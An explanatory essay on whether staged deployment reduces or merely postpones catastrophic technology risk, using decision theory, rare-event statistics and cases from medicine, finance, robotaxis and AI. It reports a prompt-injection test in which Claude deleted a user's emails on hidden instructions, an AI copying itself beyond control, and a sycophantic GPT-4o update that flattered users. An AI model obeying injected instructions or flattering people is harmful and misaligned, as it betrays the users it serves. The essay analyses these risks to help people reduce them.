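# Whether staged market deployment reduces or delays catastrophic technology risk

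## What does it mean to deploy in stages, and to reduce a risk rather than delay it?

Staged deployment means releasing a technology to a limited group or sector first, then widening its use depending on the early results. Drug companies, banks, carmakers and software firms all do some version of this, mostly to catch ordinary faults. Staging is harder to judge for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, meaning a harm too large or lasting to repair. A slow start might lower the chance of a catastrophe or only delay one, and economists have built models that support opposite conclusions about how slowly to go.

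### One release, from pilot to general use

On 26 August 2025, the AI company Anthropic released a browser extension to 1,000 of its subscribers (PPC Land, 2025). The extension lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which a fake message from an employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. In 2026 the company opened the extension to every paid plan, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

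The release to 1,000 people was a beta test, a first release to a limited number of real users to learn about the technology before releasing it more widely. Adoption is the share of users who have the technology at a given time. Staged deployment is the sequence of a beta test, a decision about whether to widen access, and a wider release. A company that widens access on a fixed schedule regardless of what happens is releasing the technology slowly, but this isn't staged deployment because it skips the decision.

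Developers can limit a deployment in several ways, and Anthropic's Chrome pilot combined four of them. Anthropic capped the number of users. It kept the extension out of some sectors by blocking sites for financial services, adult content and pirated material. It limited capability by normally requiring Claude to ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. In the general release, a separate program checks each action, and users no longer need to approve every one. Anthropic also vetted access to the pilot, looking for trusted testers who did not use their computers for anything safety-critical or sensitive. Vetting protects people but slightly weakens the evidence, because careful users with little at stake are the least likely to encounter problems.

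Regulators have also adopted the idea. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the measure as first giving registered users access through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers, and then widening access once monitoring after release has gone well. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also switch it off.

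Testing before any release is separate from deploying in stages. Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. These rates don't measure how often attacks will occur. The company's reason for going on to real users was that internal tests cannot reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears there. A beta test can reveal attacks that the testers didn't think of, but real users may be harmed by them.

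### Avoiding, shrinking and postponing a harm

Staged deployment prevents harm when evidence of a problem arrives in time for somebody to stop the rollout. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed Windows computers running its software (CrowdStrike, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, among those online during a 78-minute window. The company then announced staggered releases that begin with a small "canary" group, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024). Had it first sent the July update to one in a thousand of those machines and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have affected about 8,500. The case for staging rests mainly on this kind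 of reduction, although the outage was not a catastrophe in the strict sense and the fault was easy to catch because its effects were immediate.

Shrinking a harm means it still happens but does less damage, either because it reaches fewer people or because defences have improved in the meantime. The 8,500 crashed machines would be an example of smaller reach, and the Chrome extension may be an example of better defences. In the tougher set of attacks that Anthropic now uses, 16.7% of those that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These are Anthropic's own figures. The company trains its defences on attacks from its automated attackers, outside specialists and monitoring of real use, but it gives no breakdown, so outsiders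 can't tell how much of the improvement came from releasing in stages and how much from newer models and ordinary laboratory work.

Releasing a technology to a small group first reduces harms that grow with the number of users, but it protects much less against harms that a single user can cause for everyone, such as the escape of a dangerous pathogen.

A harm is only postponed when it arrives later at its full size. This happens when people learn nothing relevant from the early stages and don't use the extra time. A side effect that takes ten years to appear will not show up in a six-month pilot, however many people take part. Attackers may also have much less reason to target a product with 1,000 users than one with millions, in which case a pilot without attacks is weak evidence about the wide release. Postponement has some value because people would rather face a disaster later than sooner.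 But it doesn't change the total chance of the disaster, which has to be calculated over the whole life of the technology.

### What evidence does to a probability, and when it is worth having

Avoiding a harm depends on somebody changing their mind, so it helps to be exact about how much a pilot should change it. The prior is the probability given to a harm before new evidence, and the posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects them. Write H for "the technology is harmful" and W for "the pilot produces a warning". Then

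P(H given W) = P(W given H) × P(H) ÷ P(W).

Suppose a technology has a 10% prior probability of being harmful. A harmful technology has an 80% chance of producing a warning in the pilot, and a harmless one has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. The probability of a true warning is then 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and that of a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the total probability of a warning is 0.125. After a warning, the probability that the technology is harmful rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64%. After a pilot with no warning, it falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.875, or about 2.3%.

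Those are large changes in belief, but they are valuable only if they could change what somebody does. The value of information is the expected result of deciding with the evidence minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose a harmless technology is worth 100 to society, holding it back is worth 0, and a harmful one causes a loss of one of three sizes. For simplicity, the example ignores any damage during the pilot and any benefits lost while it runs.

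| Loss if harmful | Best choice without a pilot | After a warning | After a clean pilot | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | release (worth 85) | release | release | 0 |
| 500 | release (worth 40) | stop | release | 35.5 |
| 5,000 | hold back (worth 0) | stop | hold back | 0 |

In the middle row, the pilot is worth running because it removes an expected loss of 40 (0.08 × 500) and gives up an expected benefit of only 4.5 through false alarms. With a loss of 50, releasing is the right decision even after a warning, so the pilot doesn't affect the decision.

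The bottom row is the one that resembles a catastrophe. A clean pilot lowers the probability of harm to 2.3%, which is still too high to justify release when the possible loss is 5,000. A sensible decision-maker would hold back whatever the pilot showed, so the pilot has no value. If the chance of catching a harmful technology rises from 80% to 99%, however, the probability of harm after a clean pilot drops to about 0.1%. Release then makes sense, and the value of the pilot rises from 0 to 80.5. The larger the possible loss, the more sensitive a pilot has to be before a clean result can justify release.

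### Irreversibility and option value

Stopping a deployment helps only if the technology can be withdrawn. A technology is irreversible if it cannot be withdrawn once it is in use, even when everyone knows that it is harmful. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that irreversibility comes in degrees. A browser extension is near the reversible end because the company can disable it overnight, though this will not restore any emails it has deleted. A gene that has spread through wild plants is near the irreversible end.

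Economists first worked out the consequences for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in important cases, lower its net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, state the principle that a rational person who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Their experiment, in which people made a portfolio choice and then an investment choice, strongly supported this principle.

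The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the reasoning with an owner who can either keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming. In a version with invented numbers, clearing pays 50 now and 50 in the next period. Keeping the forest pays 20 now and, in the next period, either 120 or nothing with equal odds, depending on whether the forest turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material.

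Clearing at once is worth 100, and promising to keep the forest forever is worth 20 + 60 = 80, so clearing is the better of these two options. But the owner can also keep the forest for one period, find out what it holds, and then choose. That is worth 20 now plus an even chance of 120 (keep it) or 50 (clear it), which comes to 105. The extra 5 is the quasi-option value, the amount by which waiting and learning beats the better of the two immediate commitments. This result does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

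The owner has a reason to wait only if they will learn something during the first period and clearing is irreversible. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth at most 80 and clearing at once is better. If they could clear the forest now and restore it later for free, clearing at once would be worth 50 plus the same even chance of 120 or 50, for a total of 135, so there would be no reason to wait.

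This matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, where the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

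Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this option value can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, but added that some of his conclusions need changing when intermediate levels of development are possible. Staged deployment consists of such levels, so the all-or-nothing forest example is only a rough guide to it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a Resources for the Future paper, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

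Waiting can also do permanent damage. On climate change, the OECD chapter weighs the money a government cannot recover after cutting emissions against the warming nobody can reverse if it delays. A cautious rollout of a life-saving drug raises the same difficulty, because the deaths of patients still waiting for it are irreversible. So whether it is worth keeping the option to stop later depends on whether the benefits of the extra time outweigh the damage done by waiting.

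Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, apply this argument to technology. In their model, a developer can raise the scale of a technology or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Restraint now therefore preserves the option to halt later if bad news arrives, which is a way of avoiding harm in the terms used above. They add that slow scaling can allow time to build institutions or technical defences, which is a way of shrinking harm.

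### Four questions that decide the answer

The forest owner learned by doing nothing. Economists call this learning by waiting, because people find out about a risk as time passes, however much they use the technology. In learning by use, they find out only through real deployment. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, assumed that only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and showed that the argument for caution can then disappear. His example was the release of genetically modified organisms. Later models also differ in which kind of learning they assume. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society learn over time and find that adoption should be gradual, while other economists assume learning by use and can end up recommending faster adoption.

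The value of small stages depends partly on whether a release can be undone. If a technology can be withdrawn quickly and completely, a wide release is itself a kind of experiment, and small stages add less. Most technologies are only partly reversible, and they tend to become harder to withdraw as people build their work and habits around them.

If the risks of different technologies are perfectly correlated, either all of the technologies are harmful or none is, so evidence that one is harmful applies equally to the rest. If the risks are independent, society can drop the technology that proves harmful and switch to another, which makes trying several more attractive.

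The effect of staged deployment also depends on whether rivals wait. In a race, where developers gain by deploying first, one company's careful beta test may limit its own customers' exposure while a competitor releases something just as dangerous to everybody else.

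## How much can a limited release reveal about a rare catastrophe?

The worked example of Bayes' rule assumed that a pilot catches a harmful technology 80% of the time. For a rare harm, the actual rate is usually much lower and depends on how often people use the technology during the pilot.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a technology has the same small probability p of causing a particular harm. Suppose also that the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of any other. The probability of getting through n uses without the harm is then (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that still fits a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, solves

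(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, to use it.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a standard example in which an established contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one.

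Showing with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without harm. A pilot of 1,000 people who each use a product once a day would need more than eight years to reach that number. After 100 days it would have 100,000 uses, and even if none caused harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, there would be about 30,000 harmful events if ten million people then used the product daily for another 100 days.

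The bound is a limit, not a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues also work the example with a prior based on the old agent's record. After the 167 clean cases, the expected risk of the new agent is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%. This answer is more useful, but much of it comes from the old agent's record. When they tried different priors meant to express ignorance, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. A technology that might cause a new kind of catastrophe has no comparable record to draw on, so people with different priors can still disagree about its risk after seeing the same clean pilot.

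Using the upper bound everywhere is cautious, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If a pilot shows none of ten harms in n uses, their combined rate is at most about 3/n, yet adding up the ten separate bounds gives 30/n.

A high estimate of a rare event's rate can even lead to complacency. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, and at 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. A developer who overestimates how often a monitoring system raises false alarms will underrate a real warning in the same way.

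### When the uses are not independent

A thousand people using a product for 100 days supply fewer than 100,000 separate tests. They may live in one country, run the same software and repeat the same tasks. If the condition that causes the failure never arises among them, extra days of use add very little evidence about the risk.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out how much the assumption of independent tests matters. Their example uses a reliability target from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain, which is no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, reaching 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure. They then let each result depend on the one before. In the extreme case,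 every success is followed by another success, so the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a 1% chance of failing on any given demand would then have a 99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

They also consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but gives a 5% chance to positive correlation. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the system rises, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that whoever checked the results couldn't recognise a failure. They deliberately assume the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's stated views, so a real assessor might not lose confidence. But the calculation shows that more of the same testing can't settle a doubt about the tests themselves.

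### Harms that a small release doesn't contain

The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same after the pilot, but some harms appear only once enough people or firms use a technology. A trading program may be harmless when one bank uses it but dangerous when every bank does, because they would all sell at the same moment. A pilot at one bank cannot detect this, however many trades it covers.

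Gradual widening doesn't guarantee a visible warning either. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) models satellite launches into low Earth orbit, with a tipping point beyond which the orbit moves to a high-debris state. As the launch rate climbs slowly past the tipping point, the measurable quantities stay close to their values at that point for a while, and then debris jumps. If the launch rate rises eight times more slowly, it overshoots the tipping point by a quarter as much before the jump, but the delay lasts twice as long. Random fluctuations can make the jump happen sooner. A slower rollout therefore needs a longer period of observation at each stage.

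Statistical early warnings may help with thresholds of this kind. However, *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) notes that a warning may be false, and that the response to a correct one may be too weak or too late, since people need time to decide what to do.

Other harms appear only after a lag. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for this by modelling short-run harm as long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a pilot's estimate is noisy but right on average. A pilot is less reliable for a slow disease or a gradual loss of skill, because the early estimate will be too low nearly every time.

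The first users may also differ from later ones. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that people may find new applications for an AI model, and new ways of prompting it, after its release. Data from a beta test can partly correct for the gap between laboratory questions and real ones, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), but not for changes over time.

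Deliberate misuse is the hardest risk for a pilot to reveal, because a careful developer screens out likely culprits. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a product to attack others. A random pilot of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to ten million would include about 100. A pilot of vetted testers would have an even lower chance than a random one, and adding more vetted testers would not close the gap with a full release.

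### Crossing a threshold without knowing it

Thresholds and lags are most troublesome together, since people can then cross the threshold and continue for years before anything happens. Liski and Salanié (2026) model this situation in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, comparing it to a skater on ice that gets thinner further from the shore. The first crack starts the catastrophe, but nobody in the model sees or hears it. The ice holds for a while, and the damage depends on how far out the skater is when it breaks.

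In one model, a planner controls some level, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected in a pandemic. If the level ever goes above an unknown threshold, a catastrophe is certain to follow after a random delay. The planner can't see when the threshold is crossed, only the catastrophe itself. Raising the level to a new high is therefore an experiment whose result may come much later. Adoption of a technology would fit the same pattern, since the planner would have to expand its use to run the experiment and then wait to learn the result.

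Liski and Salanié call the probability that past expansion has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred, the "legacy of the past". Let F be the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level reached so far, and let S be the probability, judged from the start, of having seen no catastrophe by now. Then

legacy = 1 − (1 − F) ÷ S.

Suppose a company expands in one quick step, with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and then stops. The delay averages ten years, and the model assumes that a pending catastrophe has the same chance of striking each year. After t quiet years, S = 0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−t/10). The table compares the resulting legacy with that of a harm that always takes exactly ten years to appear.

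| Quiet years since the expansion | Legacy, random delay averaging ten years | Legacy, fixed delay of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 9 | 9% | 20% |
| 20 | 3% | 0% |

Two years without a catastrophe provide little evidence of safety if the delay between deployment and catastrophe averages ten years, and none if it is always ten years. The remaining risk from past deployment depends on when the technology spread as well as how widely. It is greater for a technology that reached half the population last year than for one that did so a generation ago.

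The best policy depends on whether cutting back would limit the damage. The planner stops expanding when the gain from a little more expansion equals

k × [(1 − legacy) × h × D + legacy × D′].

Here D is the damage from a catastrophe, D′ is the extra damage from being at a slightly higher level when it strikes, and h is the chance that a small further step crosses the threshold if it hasn't been crossed yet. The factor k, which is below 1, discounts damage that arrives later. The first term covers the risk of starting a catastrophe, and the second covers the risk of making a pending one worse.

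If cutting back would barely reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner expand further, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the planner can take the benefits until it arrives. In one pandemic simulation, the planner stops at an infection level of 50 if certain that no catastrophe has been triggered, and at 110 if certain that one has. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and it can be a rational policy.

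If the damage depends strongly on the level, the planner should reduce the level when the legacy is large. In a second simulation, which starts at an infection level of 230, the planner imposes a complete lockdown, waits while the legacy shrinks, and then lets infections climb back to 230. A larger initial legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final infection level. For a technology, this would mean recalling the product and releasing it again, justified only by the absence of a catastrophe in the years between. The developer would have to be able to withdraw the product, so this would be impossible in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits.

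Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden chose looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway. I treat this as an illustration, since three countries are too few to test the model and officials had other reasons for their choices.

### Does survival so far show safety?

The planner in this model treats every year without a catastrophe as evidence that the technology is safe, which is right if the prior and the distribution of delays are correct. People often make a looser version of this argument in public debate, saying that because we have adopted many frightening technologies and survived, the fears must have been exaggerated.

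Inferring safety from past releases runs into a selection problem when the catastrophe would leave nobody to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each adopt ten technologies in turn, with a 10% chance of extinction each time. About 349 survive. All of the survivors have a record free of catastrophe, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless, but the eleventh technology still carries a 10% risk.

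Survival can still be evidence of safety, because it is less likely if the technologies are dangerous. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the technologies were harmless or carried this 10% risk should, after surviving, lower the probability of the dangerous case from a half to about a quarter. Similarly, if 1,000 civilisations faced the risk and another 1,000 did not, about a quarter of the survivors would come from the first group. The dispute is harder to settle if the technologies are either dangerous for every civilisation or harmless for all of them, because some historian would see a perfect record either way. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence in that case.

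This dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, surviving ten technologies provides only ten trials without a catastrophe. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the risk of catastrophe per technology, which is too high to call safe.

A pilot avoids the problem as long as it harms only its participants, because people outside it remain to record the harm. A milder version can still occur if the developer relies on users' reports, because the people whom a product harms most may stop using it and so drop out of the survey.

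### Harms that one use can set off

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that external harm, the damage to people other than the developer and the user, is proportional to the number of users. That assumption fits misinformation or congestion. If 1,000 people out of an eventual ten million take part in a pilot, the pilot does one ten-thousandth of the harm of a full release over the same period, so the developer can learn from it without causing much damage.

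A small test does not keep exposure small when the thing being tested can spread on its own, as an escaped pathogen can, or an AI system that can copy itself onto other computers. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a restricted and scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the AI model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned, meaning that its behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

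If each use of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a global catastrophe, a pilot of 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of causing it. By the rule of three, a pilot would need about three million uses to have a 95% chance of revealing the danger, and it would reveal the danger only by causing the catastrophe. Limiting the number of users makes the catastrophe less likely during the pilot, but doesn't make it smaller if it happens. If the first use is certain to set off the harm, cutting the number of users from a million to one doesn't reduce the risk. Evidence about such harms has to come from other kinds of events.

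### Near misses and repairable causes

Near misses and minor harms are the obvious warning signs to look for in a limited release, because they happen much more often than catastrophes. Suppose a fault causes a minor accident once in 1,000 uses, and one in 1,000 of those accidents turns into a disaster. Observers would need about 3,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident, and about three million for the same chance of seeing a disaster.

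Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, apply a similar idea to AI models. A model asked how to make a dangerous chemical may refuse, which an ordinary test records as a pass. But the model produces its answers partly at random, and the same question might draw out useful instructions once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers measure that probability for each question, so even a test with no failures shows how likely each question is to cause one. They then fit a line to how the ten highest probabilities grow with the number of questions, and extend it to the number in a larger release.

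Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of worst-case misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. It divided 7,725 questions, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, into a test set and a simulated deployment, and found that risk in the test set was a reliable guide to risk in the deployment.

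Both studies extrapolated a long way from a small test, and the results are encouraging. But in both, the later questions came from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues also simulated attackers who don't adapt when an attempt fails, whereas real attackers do.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that a few test failures can sometimes justify more confidence in software than no failures. One possible explanation is that a few isolated failures show that the tests can detect problems, and are evidence that the tests don't all pass or fail together. But with each additional failure, an assessor needs much more testing to support the same claim.

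Near misses predict a large harm only when both have the same cause. In Anthropic's browser pilot, a hidden instruction that deletes a few emails exploits the same weakness as one that empties a bank account, so the small harm is good evidence about the larger one. The deleted emails are poor evidence about an attack that spreads from account to account and needs a million connected users to start. The satellite model has no near misses of this kind because its measurements barely change before the jump, and Liski and Salanié's model has no near misses at all.

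When failures in a pilot share a cause with a possible catastrophe, the pilot can be useful without an estimate of the catastrophe's tiny probability. One failure proves that a mechanism exists, and engineers can then reproduce it in a laboratory, work out how bad it could get and try to remove it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. They say developers should monitor early deployment for unexpected behaviour and design new tests around what they find. When a test result is worrying, developers should study why the problem arose and change the training methods to address it.

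I find this the best argument for small releases, because it holds even when the pilot is far too small for the rule of three. But the repair has to fix the underlying problem, and Shevlane and colleagues caution against changes that only improve a model's test scores. A repair can also introduce new faults. The clean uses recorded before the repair are evidence about the old version, so a developer who wants to apply the rule of three to the new version has to start counting again.

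## What have staged releases caught and missed in practice?

New medicines must go through a form of staged release, and public records cover the results for hundreds of products. The records for finance, driverless cars and AI are much thinner, and companies wrote many of them about their own products.

### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides human drug trials into four phases. The figures below come from its patient guide, *Step 3*.

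| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | gather more safety data and design the next trials | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | test for a benefit and collect most of the safety data | 25–30% |
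| 4 | several thousand | after approval | watch for problems in ordinary use | |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that 6% to 7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 4. Many of the others fail because they don't work, so the number of failures doesn't measure harms avoided. But the results of each phase inform the decision to start the next, and the FDA can halt a trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk.

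By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people can miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. In *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, Zhu and Liu (2022) tracked all 338 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2017, with a median follow-up of 7.7 years. About 93% had at least one safety event after approval, but most of these events were label changes, many of them minor. Serious events affected 82 drugs (24%), and included new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), public safety alerts, new risk-management programmes and withdrawals. Only three drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

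Among the drugs with a serious event, half had their first within 2.3 years of approval, but a quarter took more than 4.2 years, which is longer than a typical Phase 3 trial. Part of that delay is the time a regulator needs to gather evidence and act. Early suspicion also helped predict these events. Drugs for which the FDA required a risk-management programme at approval had their first serious event at about 3.3 times the rate of other drugs, after adjustment for drug type and other factors.

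The vaccine RotaShield shows how wide use can settle a question that trials leave open. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting, and the FDA licensed it in August 1998. The worry was that it might cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides inside another. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported five cases among the 10,054 infants who received a vaccine in the studies before licensing and one among the 4,633 who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

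Those studies covered several candidate vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The agency later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra obstructions per 10,000 infants. At that rate, it would have caused about one extra case among the 7,000, which nobody could have distinguished from the obstructions that infants get anyway.

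The weak signal was still useful. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and health officials encouraged doctors to report problems to a national database. By July 1999 the database held about 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Investigations confirmed the link. In October an advisory committee withdrew its recommendation for the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

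The trial of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, enrolled 71,725 infants, about ten times as many as had received RotaShield before licensing. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) reports no statistically significant rise in intussusception within 42 days. Wide use then revealed a smaller risk. The medical publisher NEJM reports one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix. If half the infants in the RotaTeq trial received the vaccine, that rate would have produced about two extra cases at most. The trial could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not one several times smaller.

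Pulling RotaShield also left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006. The CDC estimated that rotavirus caused about 50,000 hospital stays and 20 deaths a year in the United States, and 600,000 child deaths a year worldwide. In countries where the disease killed many children, RotaShield's risk might have been worth accepting.

### Financial sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a financial firm tests a new product on a limited set of customers, under a restricted licence and close supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries now have them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite sandboxes as a working example of the policy they recommend, and write that the tests reveal risks to consumers, cybersecurity and the financial system before a wider launch. They cite *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and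 colleagues, 2024) for how widely regulators have adopted sandboxes. That study is the first to evaluate how a sandbox affects firms' access to capital, and it did not measure harm.

The study measured firms' fundraising, survival and patenting. Firms that entered the UK sandbox raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, states that too little time had passed to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability.

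The study is frustrating because its design was good and could also be applied to customer losses, fraud or complaints. The regulator had admitted 118 firms in five groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, and with similar firms that never did. Such a comparison of customer outcomes would still need care, because the regulator only admits firms with sound testing plans and customer safeguards, and those firms may be safer to begin with.

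The timing of the extra funding also counts against the sandbox as a safety check. A test lasts six months, and the effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. If so, a sandbox can help a product grow before anyone has seen its test results.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service city by city. It opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by late 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week in five cities, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. A fault in how its cars respond to stopped school buses came to light nearly five years after the Phoenix launch, when a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus with its red lights flashing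 and its stop arm out on 22 September 2025.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. A school district in Austin then told the agency about 19 similar incidents there. Waymo updated the software in all its vehicles by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and filed a formal recall covering 3,067 of them in December.

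The repair did not fully work. The Austin district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

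On 23 January a Waymo car also struck a child who had stepped out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo told regulators the child had minor injuries, and said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo claims its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Even if that is accurate, a car that is safer than a human driver on average can still have a fault that it repeats whenever the same situation arises.

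City-by-city expansion limited how many buses Waymo's cars encountered before somebody noticed the fault, and shared software let the company send one repair to the whole fleet. It is less clear that the evidence affected the expansion, since Waymo announced its move into Philadelphia during the investigation. A company that fixes faults as they appear but expands regardless gets the benefit of the repairs, but not the protection that comes from being willing to stop expanding.

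### AI models

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text), is the best-known early case in AI. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the next two in May and August and the largest in November, and gave some outside researchers earlier access to study the risks.

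OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing capability. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not recall it afterwards. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. It also reported a survey in which readers found text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, which made the last step look less risky. By then the delay was also less useful, because two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the largest model in August. Nine months without visible misuse was decent evidence about a model as limited as GPT-2, but weak evidence about the far more capable models that followed.

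In April 2025, OpenAI ran a small test of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but missed a serious problem. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update reached ChatGPT's users over two days ending on 25 April. OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April, and the reversal took about a day.
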